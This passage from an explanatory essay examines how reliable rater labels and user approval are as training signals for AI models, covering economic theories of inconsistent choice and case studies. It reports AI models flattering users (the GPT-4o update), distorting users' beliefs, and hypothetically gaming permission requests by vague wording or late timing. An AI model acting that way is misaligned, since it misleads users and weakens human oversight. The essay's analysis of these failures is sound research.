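| Three quarters are certain of A, and the rest are certain of B | 75% | 100% |

Everyone has a weak preference for A only in the first case. In the second, half the raters have non-attitudes, and in the third, nobody's preference is weak.

Repeating a question doesn't always show whether people have a weak preference or none. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could mean that people picked their favorite 80% of the time in every pair, or that they had a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and guessed in the rest. Converse's 13 in 20 fits his two groups, but it also fits a public in which everybody leans to one side and chooses it about 77% of the time. If equal numbers lean each way, even three interviews give the same pattern of answers under both explanations. Converse may therefore have mistaken some weak opinions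 for no opinion.

This ambiguity hardly matters for a reward model that only has to predict the next label. It matters more if the developer wants to tailor a model to each person or report how many people support something. Even if the 75% figure is accurate, a model that gives answer A almost every time doesn't match it.

The random utility reply works best when the fluctuations come from things that ought to affect the judgment, such as whether the rater is thinking about the patient's comfort or her safety. It also works when a developer can cancel out influences that ought not to affect it. Suppose raters pick A 95% of the time when they read it first and 55% of the time when they read it second. If the developer shows each order equally often, raters pick A 75% of the time overall. Raters who cared only about order would pick it 50% of the time, so the remaining lean toward A is real.

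There is no natural ratio for mixing different wordings of a question. Suppose every rater picks A when the instructions ask for the kinder answer, but only half pick A when the instructions ask for the more responsible one. If equal numbers of raters see each version, A gets 75% of the labels. If 90% of raters see the first version, A gets 95%. Neither figure measures how strongly people prefer A, because both depend on how often the developer chose to ask each question.

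## Which judgments to count when the way of asking changes the answer

Developers can keep their choice of wording from deciding the result by counting a preference only if it stays the same however they ask. The economists Bernheim and Rangel built a formal theory on this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008).

### Choices that hold under every condition

In their framework, a person chooses from a set of options, X, under an ancillary condition, d, which is their term for an elicitation condition such as order. Write C(X, d) for the options she is willing to choose. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if:

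y is not in C(X, d) for any X containing both x and y, under any d that counts

In other words, she never picks y when she could have x.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so color is a feature of the option. The order in which a rater read two answers stops mattering once a developer picks one for a patient, so order is an ancillary condition. Hunger would still matter, because it changes what a meal is worth to the person eating it. Similarly, a user's hurry can make a short answer better for her, but a time limit on the rater doesn't.

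The relation P* can't form a cycle. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If a person were offered all three, A's presence would rule out B, B's would rule out C, and C's would rule out A. She would have nothing left to choose, but the theory assumes that she always chooses something.

This argument depends on choices from larger sets, but raters often see only pairs. Take the rater who picks B over A for accuracy, C over B for brevity, and A over C for kindness. With only these three choices, P* does form a circle. If she then picks C from all three, the circle breaks. B still ranks above A and C above B, but A and C are now unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

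### Two answers, two orders, two time limits

Suppose a developer shows four raters the two antibiotics answers in both orders, once with a limit of 15 seconds and once with three minutes.

| Rater | A first, 15 seconds | B first, 15 seconds | A first, 3 minutes | B first, 3 minutes | Ranking from all four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | B | B | B | B | B over A |
| Slow reader | A | A | B | B | None |
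| Rater who follows the order | A | B | A | B | None |
| Rater who believes A is medically correct | A | A | A | A | A over B |

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to drop choices made by someone who misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody concludes that these visitors want to be hit by a car. A choice made under such a misunderstanding counts as a mistake if the person chose differently when she understood her options.

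If the slow reader never reached B's warning in 15 seconds, the developer can drop her two hurried choices, and B then ranks above A. He needs evidence that she missed the warning, such as her answer to a question about what B said. The time limit alone isn't enough, since the pharmacist may have understood both answers in ten seconds. He also can't drop the slow reader's choices just because she picked A.

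Dropping the hurried choices doesn't help with the rater whose choice changes with the order, because she understood both answers and still changed her mind. The last rater is consistent, but all four of her choices depend on the same factual error. Dropping them all leaves the developer with no evidence of what she would prefer if she knew the facts. In extreme cases like this, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people who do understand their options.

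### Why so many pairs stay unranked

If a person chose one option when another was available, in a situation that counts, P* never ranks the chosen option below the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs. But a single contrary choice removes a ranking, and each new condition the developer tests can remove rankings but never add any.

This standard is too strict for real raters, who sometimes click the wrong button. If the developer applied the rule literally, a rater who picks B 19 times out of 20, whatever the order or time limit, would have no ranking. The developer could instead require a clear majority for B under each condition, which allows for occasional mistakes but still detects a reversal.

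Taking a majority across conditions is harder to defend, because the result again depends on how often the developer uses each condition. Bernheim and Rangel also point out that an analyst can always invent more variations. And a rarely used condition may be the one in which people understand their options best.

Asking the rater which of her conflicting choices to trust doesn't resolve the conflict either, because her reply is another choice that may depend on how the question is worded. But if she explains that she missed a sentence, the developer has evidence that she misunderstood and can drop the affected choice for that reason.

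### When each rater answers only once

Asking one person the same question four times is expensive, and she may repeat her first answer from memory. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), Goldin and Reck show what an analyst can learn when each person answers under only one of two frames (their word for ancillary conditions).

Suppose raters tend to favor the answer they read first. The developer randomly assigns each rater to one order, and 40% choose A when they read it second, compared with 70% when they read it first. If order never pushes anyone the other way, the raters fall into three groups:

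| Group | Share | Choice when A is second | Choice when A is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 40% | A | A |
| Always choose B | 30% | B | B |
| Follow the order | 30% | B | A |

Anyone who chooses A when it comes second would also choose it if it came first, so 40% of raters would choose A in either order. Likewise, the 30% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. Among these consistent raters, the share who prefer A is therefore 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%. The developer can calculate this without knowing which raters are consistent.

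Goldin and Reck need four assumptions for this result, including these three. The frame must not change what people prefer. Which frame a person sees must be unrelated to how they would choose, which random assignment guarantees. People who choose the same option under both frames must actually prefer it. This last assumption fails for the rater who thinks A is medically correct, since she makes the same mistake in both orders.

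The fourth assumption is that the frame pushes everyone the same way. Suppose instead that 10% of raters favor whichever answer they read last. They choose A when it is second and B when it is first, so the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent. Removing them leaves 30% who always choose A and 20% who always choose B, so 60% of consistent raters prefer A. Raters who favor the last answer pull the estimate toward 50%, so the developer can conclude only that the true share is at least 57%.

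### The raters who follow the order

The result doesn't show which answer the 30% who follow the order prefer. If all of them prefer B, 40% of all raters prefer A, and if all of them prefer A, 70% do. If some raters may react to the order in the opposite way, these bounds widen to 10% and 100%. Showing each order equally often would result in 55% of labels favoring A, because the order-followers' labels would split evenly.

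The order-followers may not split 57 to 43 like everyone else, because people who care more about a choice may be harder to sway. If raters who prefer B are worried about a relapse, and those who prefer A only mildly enjoy its tone, the consistent group will contain too many supporters of B. Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind in data on workplace pensions, where the employees most affected by the default were more likely to prefer enrolling.

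A developer can adjust for observable differences between raters. Suppose a quarter of the raters are pharmacists, who choose A 10% of the time in either order. The others choose A 50% of the time when it is second and 90% of the time when it is first. Of these others, 50% always choose A and 10% always choose B, so 83% of the consistent ones prefer A. If the remaining 40%, who choose whichever answer comes first, prefer A at the same rate, then 65% of all raters prefer A. The unadjusted figure is lower, at 57%, because pharmacists are overrepresented among the consistent raters.

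Varying the time limit at random can show what raters prefer when extra time makes them consistent. Suppose the figures of 40% and 70% came from hurried raters, and the figures with more time are 45% and 60%. Now 45% always choose A and 40% always choose B. Extra time has made another 15% of raters consistent, and a third of them prefer A, because the share always choosing A rose by 5 points and the share always choosing B rose by 10. Goldin and Reck call the time limit a decision quality instrument. The method works only if extra time makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change anyone's preference. The calculation also goes wrong if hurried raters miss B's warning in both orders, since they would then choose A consistently by mistake.

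### Comparing a complicated choice with a plain one

Sometimes a developer has good reason to trust one way of asking more than another. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, measured the quality of financial decisions by describing the same payment in two ways. For example, a payment could be described plainly as $20 in 72 days, or in a more complicated way as the proceeds of $10 invested for 72 days at 1% a day, compounded daily, which is also about $20. For each description, people said how much money now would be worth the same to them. Anyone who understands compound interest should give nearly the same figure both times, so the gap measures how badly a person misunderstood the complicated description.

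The team tested two versions of a compound interest lesson with Mechanical Turk workers. One was a video, and the other added practice questions with automatic feedback. Control groups had lessons on other financial topics.

| Group | Test questions answered correctly | Value now of a future dollar, complicated description | Average gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for the video | 39% | 59 cents | 24.4 cents |
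| Video | 68% | 73 cents | 22.9 cents |
| Control for video with practice | 37% | 60 cents | 25.7 cents |
| Video with practice | 69% | 75 cents | 18.6 cents |

Both lessons succeeded equally by the usual measures. Test scores rose by about 30 percentage points, and people who had tended to undervalue compound interest now valued it more. But only the lesson with practice clearly reduced the gap. The video alone did about as much harm as good because it raised everyone's valuations, including those of people who had already been right or too optimistic.

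Ambuehl and colleagues then tested the video's rhetoric and its method of calculation separately. The rhetoric alone, which included a remark attributed to Albert Einstein about the power of compound interest, raised valuations to 78 cents but had little effect on test scores. The method alone raised scores to 65% but barely changed valuations. People who watched the full video had therefore learned the method, but changed their valuations because of the rhetoric.

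The team ran the two main experiments four years apart, so the comparison between lessons isn't randomized. Choices about the plainly described payment may also contain errors, for example if people doubt that the researchers will pay. Ambuehl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such errors multiply every gap by roughly the same factor, so researchers can still rank the lessons.

A developer who trains raters can make the same mistake as someone who judged the video by its test scores. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters, if told the outcomes plainly, would want the patient to finish her tablets, and the other 30 would accept the risk of relapse to spare her stomach. When they read the full answers, 20 of the 70 are charmed by A and choose it, so A and B get 50 labels each. After an alarming lecture on relapse, those 20 switch to B, but so do 20 of the 30 who would have accepted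 the risk. B now gets 90 labels, and every rater can pass a quiz about relapse. Yet 20 raters still choose an answer that conflicts with what they want for the patient, the same number as before the lecture.

The developer can detect this by asking each rater to choose between plainly stated outcomes and, at another time, between the full answers. Good training should reduce mismatches between the two choices, not just increase the number of labels for B. The comparison works for consequences but not for tone, because a plain summary removes it.

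Practice with feedback seems worth copying, but the feedback should correct raters' beliefs about what will happen without telling them which outcome to want. Even feedback limited to beliefs may change what raters want. The practice questions covered only interest calculations, yet people who did them also valued plainly described future payments 7 to 8 cents per dollar more than the control group did. The reduction in the gap remained after correcting for this change. A developer should likewise check whether training changes raters' choices between plainly described outcomes.

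### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers usually look for a formula that describes how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried changing how people judge so that their choices fit the formula.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. It lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose that in the first clip it collects three coins while driving three squares away from the goal, and in the second it drives three squares toward the goal and collects none. The vehicle scores 0 points in the first clip and loses 3 in the second, so a person who adds up the points should choose the first. But if there are no other coins, the vehicle makes better decisions in the second, because it ends up six squares closer to the goal and will finish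 3 points ahead. Of the two common formulas for learning from such comparisons, partial return corresponds to adding up the points and regret to judging the decisions.

The team ran three studies. Each had a control group and two groups that it tried to steer, one toward each way of judging.

| Study | People per group | Steered toward adding up points | Steered toward better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
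| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teaching people to calculate that number | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

In the third study, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups said which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In a follow-up, people learned one of the calculations and then judged clips from a different game. Training in adding up points carried over, but training in judging decisions didn't, perhaps because it was tiring. Another follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. People's answers shifted significantly toward judging decisions when the question was meant to make them consider the vehicle's prospects after the clip.

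Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say these methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This claim is reasonable when the original question is ambiguous. "Which path do you prefer?" might refer to the points already won or to the skill of the driver. If two people have the same preferences but answer differently because they interpret the question differently, a clearer question removes that difference. Likewise, a developer who wants to know which answer will leave the patient better off next week could ask that directly.

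However, the experiments can't show that people's own preferences stay the same, because the researchers assigned the values. They taught participants what coins, moves and the goal were worth, and could check the results against those numbers. Real raters bring their own values, which developers don't know in advance and which training may change.

Better fit doesn't guarantee better evidence either. The people trained to add up points followed that formula more closely than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their choices did comparatively poorly. The paper attributes this to a limit on what such choices can reveal about the values behind them. Telling everyone which answer to choose would produce a perfect fit, but the labels wouldn't show what anyone preferred.

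Training improves the evidence if raters with different values still give different labels afterward. Raters who learn to consider next week's consequences can still decide for themselves how much comfort is worth compared with safety, but if they learn to give two points for warmth and ten for safety, their labels reflect the developer's values. A developer could test a training program by assigning different values to two groups of people, training both groups identically, and checking whether their labels still show which group had which values. Showing participants a number computed from the right answer would make this test too easy, because they could copy the number without thinking about the clips.

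### Is there a true preference underneath?

Correcting raters' errors seems to assume that raters have true preferences beneath those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

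The pharmacist who prefers whichever opening she reads first, sympathetic or direct, illustrates their criticism well. No fact or rule of logic establishes that one opening is better. Even if she reasoned perfectly, her choice might still depend on the order, so removing the effect of order may leave no preference.

The objection is much weaker when people are wrong about a fact. Someone who values the same $20 differently because she failed to calculate compound interest has misjudged how much she will receive. Correcting her arithmetic doesn't require any theory of her inner self. The slow reader who missed B's warning is a similar case.

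Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid the problem by respecting choices "because they are choices", whatever the reasons behind them. Thoma (2021) argues that their framework withstands this kind of criticism if economists rethink why choices matter. On this reading, if a label holds under every condition, a developer knows how the rater would choose however the question was asked, and doesn't need to claim more. But the developer must accept that some pairs stay unranked.

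Goldin and Reck's model assumes that everyone has a strict preference, including people who follow the frame, so it is more vulnerable if some people have none. The estimate of 65% for all raters depends on this assumption. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that people who follow the frame may have no preference that matters, and say that the analysis should then stop with the consistent group. The developer would then report that 57% of consistent raters prefer A and that 30% of all raters have no settled preference.

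Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea of purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A rater who says accuracy matters most in medical answers but picks the warmer, less accurate one has conflicting attitudes. A developer can point out the conflict and ask her to resolve it without assuming she already had a hidden answer.

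This works best when one attitude is clearly firmer than the other. The rater could also restore consistency by deciding that accuracy matters less to her than she thought, and structural rationality doesn't determine which attitude she should change. The pharmacist may not have any conflicting attitudes to repair, since she can consistently think that both openings are acceptable. The chatbot's message still needs an opening, so the developer can choose the shorter one or let users set the tone, but he shouldn't describe the result as what raters prefer.

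## Approval given by users during a conversation

Unlike raters, who know that they are there to judge, users are usually busy with something else when they approve of an answer. They can also show approval in several ways. Suppose the woman in the antibiotics case uses a chatbot that can also manage her appointments. She reads answer A, which says she can stop her tablets, presses thumbs-up and types "perfect, thanks". The chatbot then offers to cancel next week's follow-up with her doctor, and she clicks "Allow". A developer could log each of these three actions as an approval, though they all happened in under a minute.

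### Rating, thanking and permitting

A thumbs-up is a user's evaluation of an answer. It suggests that the answer met whatever standard the user had in mind, which might have been accuracy, kindness or speed.

Thanking is partly a social habit. If 60% of satisfied users and 45% of dissatisfied users say thank you, a satisfied user is only about 1.3 times as likely to say it as a dissatisfied one. Agreement can be better evidence of what a user now believes. "You're right, I'll stop tonight" shows that the answer persuaded her, but a misleading answer can also be persuasive.

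When a user clicks "Allow" to let a chatbot cancel her appointment, she gives consent in the strict sense, an authorization as Faden and Beauchamp use the term, because her click changes what the chatbot may do. Without it, the chatbot would have overstepped by canceling, even if she would have been happy with the result. A user who gives a thumbs-up or says thank you only reports a reaction, as a rater does with a label.

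The conditions for informed consent affect both whether a user's permission is valid and how strong it is as evidence of what she wants. Suppose she lets a chatbot cancel a follow-up appointment, but nobody told her that stopping treatment early risks a relapse. Her consent is flawed because she didn't understand why the appointment might matter, and her permission is also weak evidence of what she wants. If she instead clicks "Deny" because she misread the request, the chatbot must still leave the appointment alone, just as doctors must respect a patient's mistaken refusal of surgery, but her click is equally weak evidence.

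Permission also shows only that a user preferred allowing an action to denying it. A user asked to approve an appointment might have preferred to change it to a phone call, but could only choose "Allow" or "Deny".

### Users compared with raters

Unlike most raters, a user knows what she was trying to do. She also lives with the results, so she may eventually learn whether the advice was good, but she usually rates it before then.

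Users also choose whether and when to respond. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer gets 18 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so 64% are positive. If the chatbot then starts ending its answers with "Did that help?" and 6% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, while the thumbs-down rate stays the same, the positive share rises to 84% with no change in how many users are satisfied.

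The user also sees only one answer, so her thumbs-up doesn't show that she would have chosen it over another. She has just been talking with the model she is judging, and it may have learned to influence its judges, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of a developer relying too much on user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

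OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

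A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores answer B one point above answer A, and the users' ratings score A two points above B. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, B wins by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 2). If they count for 40%, A wins by 0.2 points, and the model learns to tell patients to stop even though the scores from both signals are the same as before.

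OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs data alone made the model sycophantic.

This release is stronger evidence of the danger of using approval to check a model. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

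Trials of this kind measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. OpenAI was therefore using some users' approval to check a model it had trained partly on other users' approval. A model that had learned to please people without helping them could easily pass this check.

### What Meta found in users' reactions

Meta lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta trained separate models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would add a thumbs-up emoji to a reply or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions correlated highly with the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

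The team still decided not to use the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because it found several biases. When a character asked a clarifying question, users often waited for the concrete answer that followed before giving a thumbs-up. The prediction model treats every reply without a thumbs-up the same way, whether the user disliked it or just carried on talking, so it gave higher scores to long answers than to questions.

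In the antibiotics case, the most useful first reply might be "What infection do you have, and what did your doctor say about finishing the course?" Few people would give that reply a thumbs-up, even though a good answer may depend on what the user says next.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model rewarded for getting a thumbs-up can learn that friendly closing remarks earn approval. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

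The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions well by recognizing the task, without learning which of two replies is better. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. A developer could reduce the first problem by comparing ratings only within the same task, but earlier turns would still influence the predictions.

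The team became more cautious after one unsuccessful release. On user traffic, a reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team then used its predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chatting only to help rank sampled replies when choosing examples for the next model to imitate.

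Nie and colleagues don't say how large each bias was, and people may use the thumbs-up differently when they want a homework answer than when they want company. But Meta's goal was engagement, which is much closer to what a user likes in the moment than to the user's long-term interests. If thumbs-ups were too misleading to optimize directly even for engagement, they are probably even less reliable for judging whether a patient got sound advice.

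### High ratings for conversations that mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They used a Claude model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each group of conversations, they calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and compared it with the baseline share across all rated conversations.

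They distinguished conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion from those in which distortion had visibly happened. For example, if Claude writes every word of a message to a user's former partner, there is a potential for distorted action because the message may not express what the user values. If the user sends it and then writes "it wasn't me", the distortion has visibly happened.

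| What Claude might distort | Example | Ratings when there was potential for distortion | Ratings when it had visibly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user's relatives are spying on them | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Claude scripts a personal message, which the user sends | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

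This is probably because people lower their ratings when they notice harm. Someone who sends a scripted message and gets blocked soon has a reason to regret it, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never discover the mistake, and may feel grateful to the chatbot for revealing what seems to be the truth. In a separate sample, most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation.

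The contrast may partly result from how the researchers identified the harm. They often recognized distorted actions by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. One sign of a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. The higher ratings for conversations with potential for distortion don't have this problem, because the researchers could classify those conversations without a sign of regret or gratitude.

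If unnoticed harm doesn't affect ratings, the value of a thumbs-up depends on how often people notice bad answers. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that seem good and 10% of those that seem bad. Suppose also that every good answer seems good, but users recognize only 10% of the bad ones. They will then approve of 82% of the bad answers, so a thumbs-up is only 1.1 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one. If they recognized 90% of the bad answers, a thumbs-up would be five times as likely for a good answer.

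This study has other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer of them to complain about, so personal conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings. They found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as programming and relationship advice, are less likely to explain the result. But the data comes only from Claude, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that came later.

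Conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs are also rare, making up 0.076% of a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Because so many people use chatbots, there could still be tens of thousands of such conversations a day. A developer who looks only at average ratings could easily miss them.

A reward model doesn't necessarily favor answers that take over a user's judgment, even when users rate them highly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to give such answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best from samples of different sizes. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgment changed little with sample size, so the reward model neither amplified nor corrected the problem on these prompts.

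### Do people generally prefer agreement?

People do not always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers to the same message. An AI grader placed each answer on a scale from strong disagreement to explicit agreement and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test items, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

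The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
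| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

In many comparisons, both answers agreed with the user to the same extent. When one answer agreed more, people chose it 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a good answer should agree with a patient who says that antibiotics don't cure colds.

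These results weaken the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people, but they are less reassuring about users. Chatbot Arena visitors, the group most like ordinary users, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while the preference in Anthropic's data fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

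Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences depend partly on the judges, the examples they see and the instructions on the form. The available answers also matter. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons were ties, so people had fewer chances to favor the more agreeable answer. Its near-zero figure therefore doesn't show that its annotators would resist flattery if they saw more of it.

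Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people respond to an assistant that is less willing to agree. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. On a test where a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the "objective" version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

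The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of the versions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard. In another, 198 people drafted emails and revised them using the assistant's feedback. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

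People who used the objective version didn't write significantly better emails than the others. In the policy discussions, they changed their opinions roughly as often as the others, though they were more likely than baseline users to become less confident. Each study had about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences.

The low ratings may have been good evidence about the assistant's manner. The researchers measured accuracy on separate tests, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so participants had little chance to reward accuracy.

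Sometimes users want affirmation and know it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming replies. A thumbs-up from such a user can be valid evidence of what that user wants, but not of what other users want.

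### Permission requests that nobody reads

AI agents that write software can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before running each command, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are routine, and a careful reader might approve just as many, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

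A better test is whether people refuse when they should. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose users approve 97% of harmless commands and, like these testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. They are then only 1.1 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one, but 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. If users want harmless commands to run and dangerous ones to stop, their refusals are much stronger evidence of what they want than their approvals.

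The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have more to lose and might be more careful. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People respond differently when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan is probably easier to understand than a command, and users see fewer plans. Users may reject a safe plan just because they want something different. But approval is stronger evidence when people often withhold it.

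Many users avoid individual permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have learned to trust the agent, grown tired of approving requests, or both.

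A standing rule can be real consent if the user understands what it covers. But many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. Someone who created such a rule to run a few tests hasn't knowingly authorized the agent to delete her files.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check may well prevent more harm than tired users do. Among sessions Anthropic had flagged for review, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The comparison wasn't randomized, so differences in users or tasks could explain some of the gap.

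An automatic check can't consent for the user. It may detect that deleting a folder is irreversible, but it can't always determine whether she still wants the folder. Her consent now depends largely on leaving a setting in place. If she read about the setting and chose to keep it, she has authorized a broad range of actions, but if she never noticed it, her not objecting is very weak evidence of consent.

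Developers should be equally careful about using approvals as training data. Since 97% of the labels would be positive, most would carry little information. An agent rewarded for getting permission might also learn to describe its actions vaguely, or to make its riskiest requests late in a session, when people are less likely to refuse.

### Collecting better approval

A developer can ask a random sample of users for ratings instead of relying on volunteers. If the developer also asked at random points in the conversation, the ratings would cover clarifying questions and wouldn't come mostly from friendly endings.

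Delayed ratings give users time to see what happened, which can reverse a favorable first impression. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically.

The patient will be able to judge the conversation better later if her infection returns, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may not, because nothing may ever happen to correct the belief. Long-term satisfaction can also reflect attachment to a chatbot. Follow-up questions should therefore cover what happened after the conversation as well as whether the user is still satisfied.

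Seeing a second answer can help users notice problems they would miss in a single answer. Some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues discovered sycophancy by comparing ChatGPT's replies with other chatbots, search results or books. Others asked the same question in different ways, or pretended to be a different person. These users were already suspicious, but a developer could give everyone the same opportunity by occasionally showing a second answer from a model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation. This would also reduce the influence of any rapport.

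If a patient sees answers A and B together, she will at least learn that they disagree about stopping the tablets. She may still choose the one that says what she wants to hear, as the Chatbot Arena results suggest. For factual questions, the developer also needs a judgment from someone with relevant knowledge.

An outside judge should not see how the user reacted. Zhang and colleagues replaced simulated users' emotional reactions with ratings from an AI judge that didn't know what the users wanted. The judge could still read the users' replies in the conversation, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.76) with the emotional scores. Compared with training on a population that had no validation-seekers, training on one that was half validation-seekers still made the model more likely to tell people who were at fault, and had asked for honesty, that they weren't at fault. The increase was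 13 percentage points with the judge's ratings and 17 with the emotional scores. An outside judge who reads "perfect, thanks" may likewise credit answer A for the patient's gratitude.

Developers should give users fewer permission requests and make each one easier to understand. An agent could describe its plan in plain language and ask for approval, then ask again only before departing from the plan or doing something irreversible. Each request should let the user change the action as well as allow or deny it.

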